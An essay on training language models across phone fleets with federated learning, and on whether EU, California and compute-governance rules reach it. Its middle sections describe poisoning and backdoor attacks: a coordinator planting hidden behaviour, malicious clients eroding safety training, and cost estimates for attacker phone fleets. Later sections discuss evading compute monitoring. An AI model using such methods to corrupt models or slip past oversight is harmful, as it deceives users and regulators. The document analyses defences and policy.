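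Even so, outsiders can check much more than before. Under the old system, a phone's owner could in principle inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what Google's server did with the updates. Now an auditor can read the training program without owning a participating phone. The published program shows how Google protects users' data, but not whether the resulting model behaves well.

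### Back to the data center

Researchers are still working on training larger models on phones. Papers discussed at a privacy workshop that Apple (2026) hosted include one on Song and Tang's method for saving memory on iPhones and one on a new way to train adapters with federated learning. But neither Google nor Apple has announced that it trains the language models it ships this way.

Google's new system trains models in a data center, so phones' memory, batteries and charging times no longer limit the training. A regulator could in principle inspect the data center, but it could be small. The keyboard models in Google's experiments needed only 14 machines.

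## Who can steer or corrupt a model trained on a fleet?

Whoever runs the coordinator decides what a shared model learns, even if millions of people own the phones that train it. Other companies may control whether phones can run the training or receive the resulting model. Phone owners have much less control, but a group of them acting together, or one attacker with many phones, can also influence the model.

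### What the coordinator controls

The coordinator chooses the starting model, the training task, the phones in each round and the rule for pooling their updates. It also decides when to stop and whether to release the result. Phone owners' main choice is whether to take part. Bonawitz and colleagues describe how Google's engineers could launch or end several experiments a day without updating the app, because phones download the training program each time they take part.

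A dishonest coordinator can corrupt the model without the phones' help, because it has a full copy and can train it further on its own servers. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested this on question-answering models with eight billion parameters. The coordinator planted hidden behaviour in the models, which otherwise performed about as well as clean ones. Planting the behaviour was harder when training was limited to a smaller adapter, but a coordinator could also plant it in the starting model before the first round.

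Secure aggregation and differential privacy do not protect the model from the coordinator, because they only limit what others can learn about users.

### Operating systems and signed updates

The maker of the operating system decides which programs may run in the background, how much memory they get and which of the phone's chips they can use. On an iPhone, these rules already prevent an outside developer from training on the graphics processor overnight unless the app stays open. Apple or Google could end another company's training across a whole fleet by tightening such rules.

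Phones also normally install an app or system update only if it carries a valid digital signature. The signature proves that the update came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that any model in the update behaves well. The key's holder can use an ordinary update to add training software to millions of phones or to replace the model they run. An app can also download new model weights from its developer's server without an app update, so an app store may never examine them.

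The table compares three kinds of operator that might train a model on phones.

| | Operating-system maker | App developer | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in the background | Sets the rules | Must follow the system's rules | Must follow the system's rules |
| Recruiting phones | Can add training to a system update | Can add training to an app people already use | Must persuade each owner to join |
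| Training data | Data from system features and its own apps | Mostly data from its own app | Whatever volunteers supply |
| Checking that phones are genuine | Runs the checking service | Can use the system maker's service | Can use that service, but then depends on its maker |
| Releasing the model | System update, app update or download | App update or download | Publishes it for others to adopt |
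| Who else could stop it | No other company on the phone | The operating-system maker | The system maker can block the app but not recall a published model |

Google has the first two roles when it trains Gboard models on Android. Meta had only the second role when it tested Papaya on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, so an app developer can train at this scale without owning the operating system. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable graphics cards join, but a similar volunteer network on phones would be in a weaker position than Google or Meta, because it would need far more participants than Covenant-72B and would have no automatic way to put its model into widely used products.

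### What a minority of clients can do

Under federated averaging, clients that train on harmful examples pull the shared model toward harmful behavior. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Llama model with seven billion parameters and ten simulated clients, three of which trained on examples of harmful requests answered in full. Each of the 100 rounds used three of the ten clients, chosen at random. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with a newer Llama model.

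The table shows how often another language model judged responses to harmful requests to be safe. The last two columns are also for three malicious clients, and show the best result from existing defences and from the paper's own defence.

| Experiment | No malicious clients | Three of ten malicious | Best existing defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
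| Tao and colleagues | 75.8% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 77.1% |

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, two malicious clients were enough to reduce the score to 20.8%. The attack did not make the model much less helpful with ordinary questions in either experiment, so a company that tested only helpfulness might not notice it.

Ye and colleagues started with a Llama model that had only been pre-trained, so their attack prevented it from learning safe behaviour from the honest clients rather than removing existing safety training. A model with thorough safety training might resist the attack better.

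Malicious clients can also make a model less accurate. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated two malicious clients and five honest ones. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, accuracy fell by about 6% to 26% across models with 67 million to 500 million parameters. The malicious updates resembled honest ones in size and direction, so common filters would have had difficulty finding them. However, the attackers could see some of the honest clients' updates, which secure aggregation would have hidden.

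### Limiting the size of updates

Without a limit on the size of updates, a single client can dominate the average. Suppose a model has one parameter, 999 clients report a change of +0.01, and one malicious client reports −1,000. The average is then about −0.99. If the coordinator clips every update to a maximum size of 0.01, the average is 0.00998, close to the 0.01 it would be without the malicious client.

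*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence on image-recognition models. Without a limit on update size, one client could make the model misclassify a chosen kind of image after taking part in a single round. A limit prevented this, and a suitable limit also stopped a client that took part in every round from causing errors on common kinds of image. It worked much less well for rare images, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest clients have such images and honest updates therefore do little to correct the error.

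The privacy guarantee described earlier also limits poisoning, because training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any one phone. But the guarantee is weak against an attacker with many phones. One phone can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and for k phones that limit grows to e^(kε). With an ε of 1, ten phones could in theory make a particular outcome about 22,000 times as likely.

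### Filtering out unusual updates

Outlier-resistant averaging reduces the influence of values that differ greatly from the rest. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 is 21.6, but the median is 2. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another method, Krum, selects the update closest to its neighbours.

Such methods barely helped in the language-model experiments. Ye and colleagues suggest that learning to answer a harmful request in detail changes the model much as learning to answer an ordinary one does. In one test, Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

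The small cohorts probably made things worse. If three of ten clients are malicious and each round selects three at random, malicious clients are in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and taking the median of the updates cannot help in those rounds. If 30% of a large fleet were malicious, a random cohort of 6,500 phones would almost never have a malicious majority.

Filters can also exclude honest people with unusual data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared pooling rules on an image task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a less strict version, reached 86.2%, but it has to compare every pair of updates, which means about 21 million pairs for a cohort of 6,500 phones.

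Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise malicious updates, and the coordinator gives suspicious updates less weight. This restored the model's safety almost completely. However, the classifier learned from examples in the same datasets that the malicious clients used, so a new kind of attack might be harder to recognise. The classifier also needs retraining for each base model.

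The method would be hard to use on phones. The version in the table makes each client train a second adapter just for the check, which doubled measured graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. The other two versions stop updating clients' scores after the first 20 rounds, which would not work when new phones join every round.

### Checking updates without seeing them

With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the phones' updates, so it cannot calculate a median or run a classifier on individual updates. Cryptography could in principle allow these computations without revealing the updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the general-purpose methods too resource-intensive to be practical. Even clipping becomes harder to enforce, because each phone has to clip its own update and a malicious phone may not.

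The solution in *RoFL* is for each phone to prove that its update is small enough without revealing it:

1. The phone creates a commitment to its update, a digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The commitment hides the numbers but prevents the phone from changing them later.
2. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers in the commitment are within the size limit. The proof reveals nothing else about them.
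3. The server checks the proof and confirms that the masked upload contains the same numbers.

*ByzSFL* (2025) points out that *RoFL* needs a commitment for every parameter, which greatly increases communication. Another early system saves work by checking only a random selection of the numbers, so it could miss a change to the others.

Some systems also have to abandon the round if they detect a cheating client, so one malicious phone could keep disrupting training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that removes invalid contributions and continues the round. It takes three exchanges between the phones and the server, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 clients. Its tests assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out, which is below the typical dropout rate in Google's system. The protocol protects the result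 only if the server follows the rules.

A proof that an update is within the size limit does not show that the update is harmless, because a phone can train normally on harmful text and stay within the limit. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) goes somewhat further with a probabilistic check that takes less computation and also supports pooling methods that resist outliers.

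Another possible compromise is to split large cohorts of phones into groups and calculate a secure sum for each. Google's 2019 system did this because the computation needed for secure aggregation grew quickly with the number of phones. The server could compare the group totals and look for unusual ones, although a few malicious phones among hundreds might not stand out. Google's newer server-based system avoids this problem because the program inside the trusted execution environment can limit each user's influence directly.

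### Checking the phones

With device attestation, a phone provides signed evidence that it is a genuine device running an unmodified app. The coordinator checks this evidence before accepting the phone. Google uses attestation because it cannot check the owners' accounts when phones take part anonymously. Attestation makes it harder for an attacker to use a server to imitate thousands of phones, or to send updates from an altered app.

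Attestation cannot show whether someone wrote the text on a phone to steer a model. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a "content farm" of genuine phones could be used this way, but they leave the problem unsolved. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still described verifying the code on phones as possible but difficult. Their goal for 2025 onward was for phones and servers to verify each other.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

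Google's live tests before a release should reveal a large loss of quality, but a small loss is harder to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a company whose model reaches about 80% accuracy. The company may never learn that the model would have reached 85% without an attack.

Ye and colleagues repaired their model without trying to identify the malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples written by another language model. The examples included helpful answers to ordinary requests and safe responses to harmful ones. This raised the safety score from 26.0% to 84.2%, higher than without an attack, and left helpfulness almost unchanged. When the damaged model wrote the examples, the score rose to 72.9%.

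This method works with secure aggregation because it needs only the finished model. But it can fix only the kinds of behaviour that the company thinks to cover, and hidden behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances might survive. It also puts the last stage of training on the coordinator's server, where the company can override what the model learned from the phones.

### From ten clients to thousands of phones

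Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 and 100 clients, keeping the malicious share at 30%. With 100 clients, the safety score fell from 54.6% to 9.4%, so the attack worked at least as well as in the original experiment. Later studies have also used large malicious shares; *FedLNS* (2026), for example, tested a defence with 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious.

Controlling such a large share of a real fleet would be much harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, point out that 25% of Gboard's users would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can change only the data on phones, and 0.01% for one who can also change the updates. The table applies these shares to two groups of phones that Google has used for Gboard.

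| Share of phones | Portugal, 0.83 million available | Brazil, 16.6 million available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 83 | 1,660 |
| 0.1% | 830 | 16,600 |
| 30% | 249,000 | 4.98 million |

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25. At that price, enough phones to make up 30% of the Brazilian group would cost about $125 million, before paying anyone to operate them and avoid detection. But enough for 0.1% of the Portuguese group would cost only about $21,000, so the limit they consider realistic may be too low for models with few users.

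The simulations of these smaller shares of malicious clients had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which 25 to 50 took part in each round. With plain averaging, attacks at the realistic limits reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 10 percentage points. With clipping, accuracy dropped by no more than about one point, in most cases even when 1% of clients were malicious.

Google's larger cohorts would change how such an attack works. If 0.1% of phones are malicious, only about 5% of rounds with 50 phones include one. With 6,500 phones, nearly every round would include at least one, and the average round would include 6.5. This would help the attacker if the server didn't clip updates. But if the server clips updates and weights them equally, the malicious phones would supply only about 0.1% of the updates being averaged and couldn't make up for that by sending larger ones.

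These results are reassuring about attacks that make a model less accurate overall. But Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test attacks on particular behaviours or the fine-tuning of language models. In those cases, the number of malicious examples may matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern also held for fine-tuning.

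Those experiments used ordinary centralised training, without the limits that a federated system can place on each user's contribution, so they do not show that a few hundred phones could corrupt a model trained on millions. But they make it risky to assume that an attack is harmless if the malicious share is small enough.

An attacker working inside the company that develops the app could corrupt a much larger share of the phones. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an insider could probably control the server too, and would then have no need to corrupt phones.

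## Would rules built on data centers reach this training?

Some AI rules apply to the company that releases a model, and others apply to the hardware that trains it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate companies. Both use compute thresholds, but neither exempts training outside a data center. Proposals to register large clusters or track chips would apply to hardware, as export controls do, and a phone falls far below any threshold they are likely to include.

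### What the EU's AI Act counts

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

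The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

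A company has no obvious way to avoid these definitions by training on phones. Providers have the same duties wherever they are based, and releasing a model inside an app on an app store counts as putting it on the market. To estimate compute, a company can multiply the number of "GPUs or other hardware units" by their peak speed, their average utilisation and the time they ran. If a model results from averaging weights, the compute used to produce all of those weights counts, so a company cannot treat each phone as a separate small training run.

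Some of the work phones do would not count. The guidelines let companies leave out the compute a device uses when it recomputes activations to save memory. For models without systemic risk, they count only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. That presumably excludes the work of phones that finish too late for the coordinator to use their updates.

Another exclusion matters more for models small enough to run on phones. When a small model learns from a larger one through distillation, the compute that trained the larger model does not count toward the small model's total. A phone model could therefore gain abilities from a model far above the threshold while staying well below it.

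### An adapter trained on a million phones

Suppose a company fine-tunes a three-billion-parameter language model on a million phones and ships the adapter to users in the EU. The original model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is within the range of the small models that the Commission examined. By the guidelines' formula, its training took:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Each phone then makes one pass over 4,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens across the fleet. Adapter training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so the phones perform:

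4 × 3 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This adds less than 0.03% to the total. The table compares the case with the legal thresholds, including California's.

| Threshold | FLOP required | FLOP in this case | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, EU | 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 180% |
| Becoming a provider by modifying someone else's model, EU | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08% |
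| Systemic risk, EU | 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8% |
| Frontier model, California | 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 0.18% |

The company's duties under the AI Act depend mainly on whether it made the original model. If it did, it is already the provider, and the European Commission treats any later training it does, however little compute that uses, as part of the same model's development. The company must keep its documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to the new training data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy used. The company must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, even if all the computing took place in people's homes.

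Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold of 6 × 10²² FLOP in this case. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Training the adapter took 1,250 times less compute than the first threshold and about 700 times less than a third of 10²³ FLOP.

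The fleet could supply enough computation to cross the one-third threshold. At the middle rate estimated earlier, a million phones training four hours a night would take about 42 nights. But each phone would have to process 5 million tokens by going over the same 4,000 tokens 1,250 times, which would be a poor way to improve a model.

The adapter would have the same legal status if the company had trained it on a server. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and most fine-tuning in data centers falls far below it. The adapter is exempt because its training used little compute, and training on phones only makes the amount harder for an outsider to check.

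Compute is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In one of the poisoning experiments described earlier, a few malicious clients made a model much less safe in only 100 rounds of adapter training. The guidelines could still cover such cases, because the one-third line is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models, so a phone-sized model that lost its safety training might not qualify. The Commission's FAQ also presents the one-third line as the test itself.

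If volunteers trained and released a new general-purpose model together, their coordinator would usually be the provider under the guidelines. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence would remove some documentation duties unless it posed systemic risk. The guidelines also mention that the group itself might be the provider, but it is hard to see how the Commission would enforce duties against an anonymous group with no coordinator.

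Besides its rules for models, the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. These rules can apply to an app that contains the adapter, regardless of how much compute the training used. The timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. To use these powers, it needs to know that a model exists and who provides it, but it does not need to find the computers that trained the model.

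The 10²⁵ threshold may soon change. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A review was among the Commission's 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission raises the threshold, models trained on phones will be even further below it.

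### How California counts later fine-tuning

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so the low-precision arithmetic of a phone's NPU would count.

The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning the developer does later. A developer that used 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and another 2 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold. A million phones training every night at the middle rate would take almost four years to do that fine-tuning.

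A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

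California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The state sets no compute threshold for such a substantial modification. This approach could cover a small but important change that the EU's one-third test would miss, though the company makes the first judgement and the rule applies only to frontier models.

The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This most naturally means compute the company uses itself, but because the law also counts the original training run, it could be argued that the original developer's compute counts too.

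The law requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. If frontier models ever became small enough to train on phones, federated learning would send unreleased versions to strangers' phones in every round. Giving third parties a model mainly to develop it does not count as deployment, so the developer might not have to publish a report for each version. It would still have to explain how it secured the copies.

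None of this applies to the worked case, because the three-billion-parameter model's compute is less than a five-hundredth of California's threshold, whoever trains the adapter. The Legislature wrote that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which would be especially difficult for a model trained on phones.

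New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Data-protection law

Data-protection law has no compute threshold, so it is more likely than either AI law to cover a small model trained on phones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies based in the EU, wherever they process personal data, and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

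The main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. In federated learning this would normally be the company that runs the coordinator, because it chooses the purpose and writes the program that reads people's messages. The company would probably still be a controller even if it never saw the messages. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller even though it received only anonymous visitor statistics. The ruling applied the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in much the same way.

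In the worked case, the company would need a legal basis for the training, such as users' consent, and would have to tell users about it. It might also have to assess the risks to users in advance. These duties would apply to the training on the phones, but they would apply to the uploaded updates only if the updates counted as personal data. The Spanish and EU data protection authorities advise companies to judge that case by case.

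The GDPR is a poor substitute for AI safety rules. It regulates how a company uses personal data, so a company could comply fully and still produce a model that gives dangerous advice. If the phones trained only on artificial text that the company had sent them, the GDPR would barely apply to the training.

### Why a fleet is not a cluster

The best-known attempt to track large clusters was a US executive order from October 2023. Its reporting rule covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The rule applied only to machines in the same data center. The US government revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains a useful example of how a registration rule could work.

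The Commission's guidelines give the peak speed of an H100 graphics card as 989 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A phone is far slower. Apple advertised 35 trillion operations per second for the NPU in the iPhone 15 Pro Max, but the phone trained a language model at about 170 billion operations per second.

Together, about three million of these phones would have a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. They wouldn't be a cluster under the order, because they are not in one data center and their connections are much too slow. A phone uploading at 60 megabits per second, a typical home speed, has less than a thousandth of the required bandwidth.

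A new rule could define a cluster by who coordinates the machines instead of where they are. A fleet would then count in principle, but it would probably still fall below the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Google's system had at most about 10,000 phones taking part at once in 2019. At the middle training rate of 10¹¹ FLOP per second per phone, their combined rate would be about that of one H100 at its peak. A fleet would need a billion phones training at the same time to reach the threshold.

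Lowering the limit would not help much. A limit low enough to include 10,000 phones would also include a single graphics card, and registering every computer of that size would make the few important ones hard to find.

Decentralised training on graphics cards would not have met the 2023 threshold either. Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model described earlier, used about 135 cards at a time across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could cross compute thresholds with dispersed hardware, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on clusters.

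### Registries, export controls and electricity meters

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip. This could help a government notice when someone collects many graphics cards in small groups, as long as the cards are powerful enough to be on the list. It would be much less useful for phones. The phones in a fleet belong to ordinary people who bought them for other reasons, so a list of owners would not show which company was using the phones for training.

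Export controls also work chip by chip. The main US threshold from October 2023 was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The NPU in the iPhone 15 Pro Max scores about 280 if its advertised speed is for 8-bit operations. Connecting a million phones does not raise the score of any chip in them. Ansari lists combining slower chips among the workarounds that export controls cannot currently detect.

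Some proposals would build the monitoring into the chips, which would count their operations or stop at a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. These proposals concern data-center chips. Extending them to phones would put a government-mandated meter in a device that people carry everywhere, which would raise obvious privacy objections.

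Other monitoring relies on cloud companies. They can check the identity of large customers, and their billing records show how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In one test Ansari describes, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, although nobody had tried to fool it. A company that trains on phones rents no chips for the training. It needs a server only to send out the model and pool the updates, which takes very little computing.

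Power use would not reveal the training either. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day. A million phones would use more than four times as much in a night, but each household would use only 0.016 kilowatt-hours, too little to notice on an electricity meter.

Even so, a large fleet would be hard to keep secret. The company must install its training program on other people's phones, and any owner could inspect it. Outside researchers have already extracted a federated model from Google's keyboard app. The operating-system maker can also see which apps do heavy work in the background. The company could hide only the scale of the training and how it changes the model, while in a data center it could also hide the software and the machines.

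Regulators already often rely on what companies tell them. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. A fleet's coordinator could report its total compute as easily as a data-center operator could, because it knows how many phones took part and roughly how much text each one processed. But a regulator would have less physical evidence to check that total against.

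### Does decentralised training undermine compute rules?

Most of the debate about training outside large data centers concerns graphics cards. Some of the arguments also apply to phones, but often for different reasons.

A large data center is easy to find, and a government can order its owner to stop a dangerous training run. Kryś and colleagues worry mainly that detection and shutdown will become harder if low-communication methods let developers spread their training across many sites. A developer could also avoid a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several cloud companies, which might not notice unless they shared information.

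Stopping a finished model could become harder too. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who wants to offer it to many users still needs specialised computers, usually in data centers, and a government can cut off access to those computers. Kryś and colleagues fear a network in which many people train and run a model together, with no central coordinator that a government could order to stop. They also expect large companies to keep their lead and think restricting access to chips will remain useful.

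Training on phones is harder to detect than training in a data center because there is no large building to find. It can usually still be stopped, since a fleet run by a company has a coordinator that can end the training at once, and the operating-system maker can block it. The finished model is harder to stop because a phone-sized model needs no data center to run. The company would have to replace it through an update, and phones that never install the update would keep the old version.

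In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in Transformer, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated because few organisations own enough hardware to train a leading model. Only about a dozen companies have data centers with enough compute, even when counting several sites together. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Building many smaller sites in secret would also be difficult, because each would still be large and they would need a lot of new fibre-optic cable between them.

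The article is mainly about companies that link their own data centers, but it briefly considers a network of ordinary computers. In it, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model this way. Reinforcement learning could weaken that argument because the machines would exchange updates less often, though Erdil considers its effects highly uncertain.

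Billions of people own a smartphone, and a recent one can fine-tune a small model, so capable hardware is no longer limited to a short list of owners. But only a few companies can run a program on millions of those phones and deliver the result to their users. Heim and Pilz's reassurance therefore still partly holds, provided that regulators track who controls the software instead of who buys the chips. It would not cover a popular app from a smaller company, which might have millions of users without owning any data center.

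Dean Ball has a more basic objection to compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, Ball argues that any fixed threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies cross the threshold, which puts pressure on lawmakers to raise it. Developers also learn to get more from the same compute, so models below the threshold become as capable as those it was meant to cover. Ball gives the example of eight-billion-parameter models that matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months, although GPT-4 was reportedly more than 200 times as large.

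Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect, because it improves results without adding to training compute. If a rule requires data centers to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, developers can also avoid being identified by spreading training across sites and staying below that amount at each one. Ball did not expect the extreme case of decentralised training, in which millions of people train a model on their personal devices.

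Ball's point about efficiency fits phones better than the point about splitting up a training run. The compute that goes into a phone adapter is already far too small to matter legally, so a developer doesn't need to hide it. Such an adapter could become important because the small models on phones keep getting better. In the Commission's list, compute follows model size only loosely. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, below the threshold for a general-purpose model, while one with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³, well above it.

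Both laws provide for updates. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold or designate individual models, and California must review its definitions every year. These provisions let regulators respond to a capable small model once they know about it, but do not ensure that anyone will report it to them.

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research argues the opposite, that decentralisation would make AI safer. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposes networks in which people contribute computing power in return for part ownership of the model. A handful of companies now decide how to build the most capable models, largely out of public view. An open network would let more people see how the training works, take part in decisions and use the result. Long acknowledges that no single participant could stop the training of a collectively owned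 model, a serious drawback he calls the "No-Off Problem".

The plan depends on payment, because volunteers alone have never supplied enough computing power. As evidence that payment works, Long points to Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times what 350,000 H100 cards would draw. But Bitcoin machines cannot train models, and no system yet combines everything Long's network needs, including protection against malicious members and a way to split large models across unreliable machines.

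Ownership has value only if nobody can copy the whole model out of the network. Outside researchers could then test the model only through the network, which limits the transparency that is supposed to make it safer. Long also has a commercial interest in the idea, since Pluralis develops this kind of training.

Company-run training on phones would offer few of the benefits that Long describes. Phone owners get no share of the model and no vote on its training, and secure aggregation prevents even the company from seeing what each owner contributed. Owners could not expect to earn much from a paid network either. If a million phones match about 32 data-center graphics cards, as estimated earlier, each phone does about 1/31,000 of one card's work. If a card earned $100 a day, a phone would earn about a third of a cent a day.
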